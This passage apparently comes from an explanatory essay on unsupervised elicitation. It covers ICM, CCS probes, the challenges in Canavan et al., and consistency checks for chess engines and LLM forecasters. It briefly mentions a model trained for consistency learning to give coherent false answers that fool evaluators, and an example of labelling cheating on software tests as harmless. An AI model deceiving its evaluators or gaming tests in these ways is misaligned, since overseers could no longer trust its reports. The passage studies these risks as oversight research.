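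With 2,560 claims, there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM cannot try them all. It starts by labelling about eight claims at random. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the existing labels, and resolves any contradictions. ICM keeps the change if the score rises, and keeps it with probability e^(−d/T) if the score falls by d. T shrinks during the search, so ICM can escape a bad start but is less likely to accept a lower score later. It can also return to a claim and relabel it. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

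They then trained Llama 3 models on the labels and tested the models on new examples. For comparison, they also trained models on reference labels and tried an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe on the model's internal activity to give confident and opposite answers to a claim and its negation.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | With reference labels | With CCS |
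|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a factual question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The reference labels for the two replies came from individual annotators, while the answer key was the majority vote of four people. ICM could therefore score higher than the reference labels by avoiding one person's idiosyncrasies.

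The blog task comes closest to testing an unstated regularity, since human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. The model had evidently picked up cues that they missed or did not know how to use, and ICM drew on those cues without any labels. The researchers could check the model's accuracy because the bloggers had reported their gender.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues changed some of the correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's. Models did better with ICM's labels. ICM's mistakes were therefore not random, and probably followed the model's own idea of which answers were right.

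Wen and colleagues also tried a version of ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. They trained one assistant using ICM's labels and another using Anthropic's human labels. A separate Anthropic model scored the two assistants' responses about equally on average. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

ICM failed when the researchers chose an idiosyncratic criterion. They built pairs of poems and defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. Asked only which poem was better, the model labelled the pairs no better than chance. It could presumably tell which poem contained the word "sun", but this concept was not salient, meaning the model would not readily use it to judge poems. A failure of ICM therefore does not show that a model lacks the relevant information.

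### Three harder kinds of data

In Wen and colleagues' main tests, the concept they wanted was apparently already salient to the models. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built less favourable datasets and tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models. In place of ICM they used bootstrapped prompting, a similar method that takes less compute. A model labels some examples, then relabels them several times, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found these labels about as accurate as ICM's.

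They also tested CCS and a similar probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the model's activity varies most between the "true" and "false" versions of each claim. They trained an easy-to-hard probe on correctly labelled simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would also work on difficult questions.

The first set of tests added distractions. In a maths task, the prompt included an answer from a "professor" that matched one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of a solution usually altered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

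The researchers asked which political statements in a collection were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the researchers asked which news comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. CCS and PCA probes worked as well or better when all the maths solutions in the training set were wrong, but much worse when all of them were right. In a more realistic task, the methods had to recognise malicious computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe achieved an AUROC above 0.75, with 0.87 on the larger Llama model but 0.67 on the smaller one. The imbalance could not affect this probe because it never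 used that training data.

The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions middling scores, since they have no objectively correct answer. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the total variation in scores came from the maths solutions. A method that scored both kinds of claim with equal confidence would get about 50%, and one that gave every opinion the same middling score could approach 100%. Every method tested got less than 60%. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but gave the opinions equally confident scores, and CCS mostly separated maths from politics.

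The researchers tried two remedies. First, they trained a probe on both the CCS objective and the easy labels, hoping the labels would exclude irrelevant concepts. Second, they combined 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble, hoping some would track the truth. Both remedies sometimes improved the results, and ensembles of PCA probes were the only method that tracked factual correctness rather than political leaning. But neither remedy worked reliably across the three kinds of data.

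These results also somewhat overstate how well the unsupervised probes would work without labels. Such a probe can divide claims into two groups without indicating which group is true. Canavan and colleagues used the answer key to decide, but an evaluator with no labels would need another method.

### Contradictions without an answer key

Evaluators who cannot tell which of a model's answers are true can still check whether the answers are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for models that know more than their evaluators.

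Suppose a model gives a 0.6 probability that an event will happen and 0.5 that it will not. These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so at least one is wrong, though the sum does not show which. Someone could exploit the error by selling the model two tickets at prices that match its probabilities. One costs 60p and pays £1 if the event happens, and the other costs 50p and pays £1 if it does not. The seller collects £1.10 and pays out £1 whatever happens.

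The contradiction also gives a minimum size for the error. If the true probability of the event is p, then:

total error = |0.6 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)| ≥ 0.1

The total error is 0.1 if p is between 0.5 and 0.6, but 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 if p is 0.1. A model that answered 0.9 and 0.1 would pass the check, yet its total error would be 1.6 if p is 0.1. Passing the check therefore does not limit how large the error can be.

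Fluri and colleagues showed that such checks can catch mistakes by a model that no person can beat. They tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In a position with no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. Yet Leela's scores differed by more than 0.1 across rotations and reflections in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move and then, once that move had been played, lowered its estimated chance of winning from 68% to zero. A few of the AlphaZero moves that served as correct answers in the grandmaster study may have been mistakes of this kind.

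Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten logical rules. One is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, must equal the probability of both A and B. They scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against the model under a standard betting scheme. Among models from 2024, the more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules, especially those about conditional probabilities, but others were barely informative. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which uses stock-market forecasts, also reports that more coherent models tend to be more accurate.

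Consistency may therefore help to compare forecasters before outcomes are available, but removing a forecaster's contradictions does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy certain rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and their accuracy did not improve.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) compares several ways of correcting a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities (an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not). A language model with no special training for the task removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Adjusting the forecasts mathematically to make them consistent also removed every measured contradiction,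 and it improved the score by 2.8%.

In the most accurate method, Yuan and colleagues trained a model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. This improved the score by 9.3% but left some contradictions in place. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain evidently came from evidence in the reasoning that cannot be calculated from the probabilities.

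*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced its contradictions, although the training did not target them. This suggests that the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises partly because better forecasting makes a model more consistent, rather than the reverse.

Researchers disagree about how common contradictions are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably, while Yuan and colleagues found frequent contradictions when they asked about related events separately. *Dutch Books for Language Models* offers a possible explanation. It found that coherence depended strongly on how researchers asked for the forecasts, and was worse when the events had richer logical relationships.

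A more basic limitation is that consistency checks can't detect a coherent falsehood. Someone who believed in miasma could answer a long list of questions about smells and disease without contradicting themselves. Christiano and colleagues warn that training a reporter to be consistent could teach it to play a "look consistent game", giving false answers that agree with each other. They suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth.

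### From coherent labels to a true answer

To trust an answer from a method like ICM, an evaluator has to accept that the labels are coherent, that they follow the concept in the question, that this concept reflects the model's own best information, and that the information is correct.

Coherence is the only one of these that an evaluator can check without labels, but more than one set of labels can be coherent. Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless is consistent, but so is labeling lying and cheating as more harmless. ICM selects the sensible labels only because the pretrained model already associates "harmless" with honesty and correct code.

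The labels might also follow a different concept from the one asked about, as they did when they followed political leaning instead of factual accuracy. An evaluator who suspects a particular distraction can add it at random and see whether the labels change, as Canavan and colleagues did with the professor.

Even if the labels concern the right subject, they may reflect what people would say about it rather than what is true. A pretrained language model has learned to predict human writing, so "what an expert would write" could be as salient to it as "what is true". The test of factual questions contains many common misconceptions, so a score of 91% is evidence that the model isn't simply imitating popular belief. But informed people also know the correct answers, so the test can't distinguish truth from expert opinion. The blog task is better evidence, because a model that imitated the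 human annotators would have scored about 60% instead of 80%.

Christiano and colleagues suggest a stricter sign of knowledge. Some feature of the model's computation should track the fact in question, and that tracking should improve the model's performance. Researchers could test for this by suppressing the feature and seeing whether performance drops.

Finally, the model's best information may be wrong, like the honest referee's. The only direct evidence is the model's accuracy on similar questions with known answers, and the unanswered questions may be harder. If the labels are coherent and an evaluator gives each of the other three premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%.

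### Patterns that no question names

Unstated regularities are the hardest case, because all of these methods start from a question in human words and look for something in the model that corresponds to it. Christiano and colleagues worry that there may be no simple correspondence, a problem they call ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables. Unstated regularities also create a mismatch in the other direction, since the model may rely on a pattern that people have no word for and would not think to ask about.

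ICM can get around this when the pattern predicts something that people can ask about. For example, people can ask which posts a man wrote, even if nobody can describe the cues that distinguish them. Researchers could then study the model's labels to look for those cues, much as Delavari's team looked for differences between male and female retinas in altered photographs. But if a familiar rule and an unnamed one imply different labels, the search may well settle on the familiar rule because it is more salient.

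The labels also don't describe the pattern in words, although models can sometimes do this for the hidden rule of an invented world. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a future successor to AlphaFold might be much cheaper to train than a model that could explain why proteins fold as they do. Biologists might then have accurate predictions long before they had an explanation to test.
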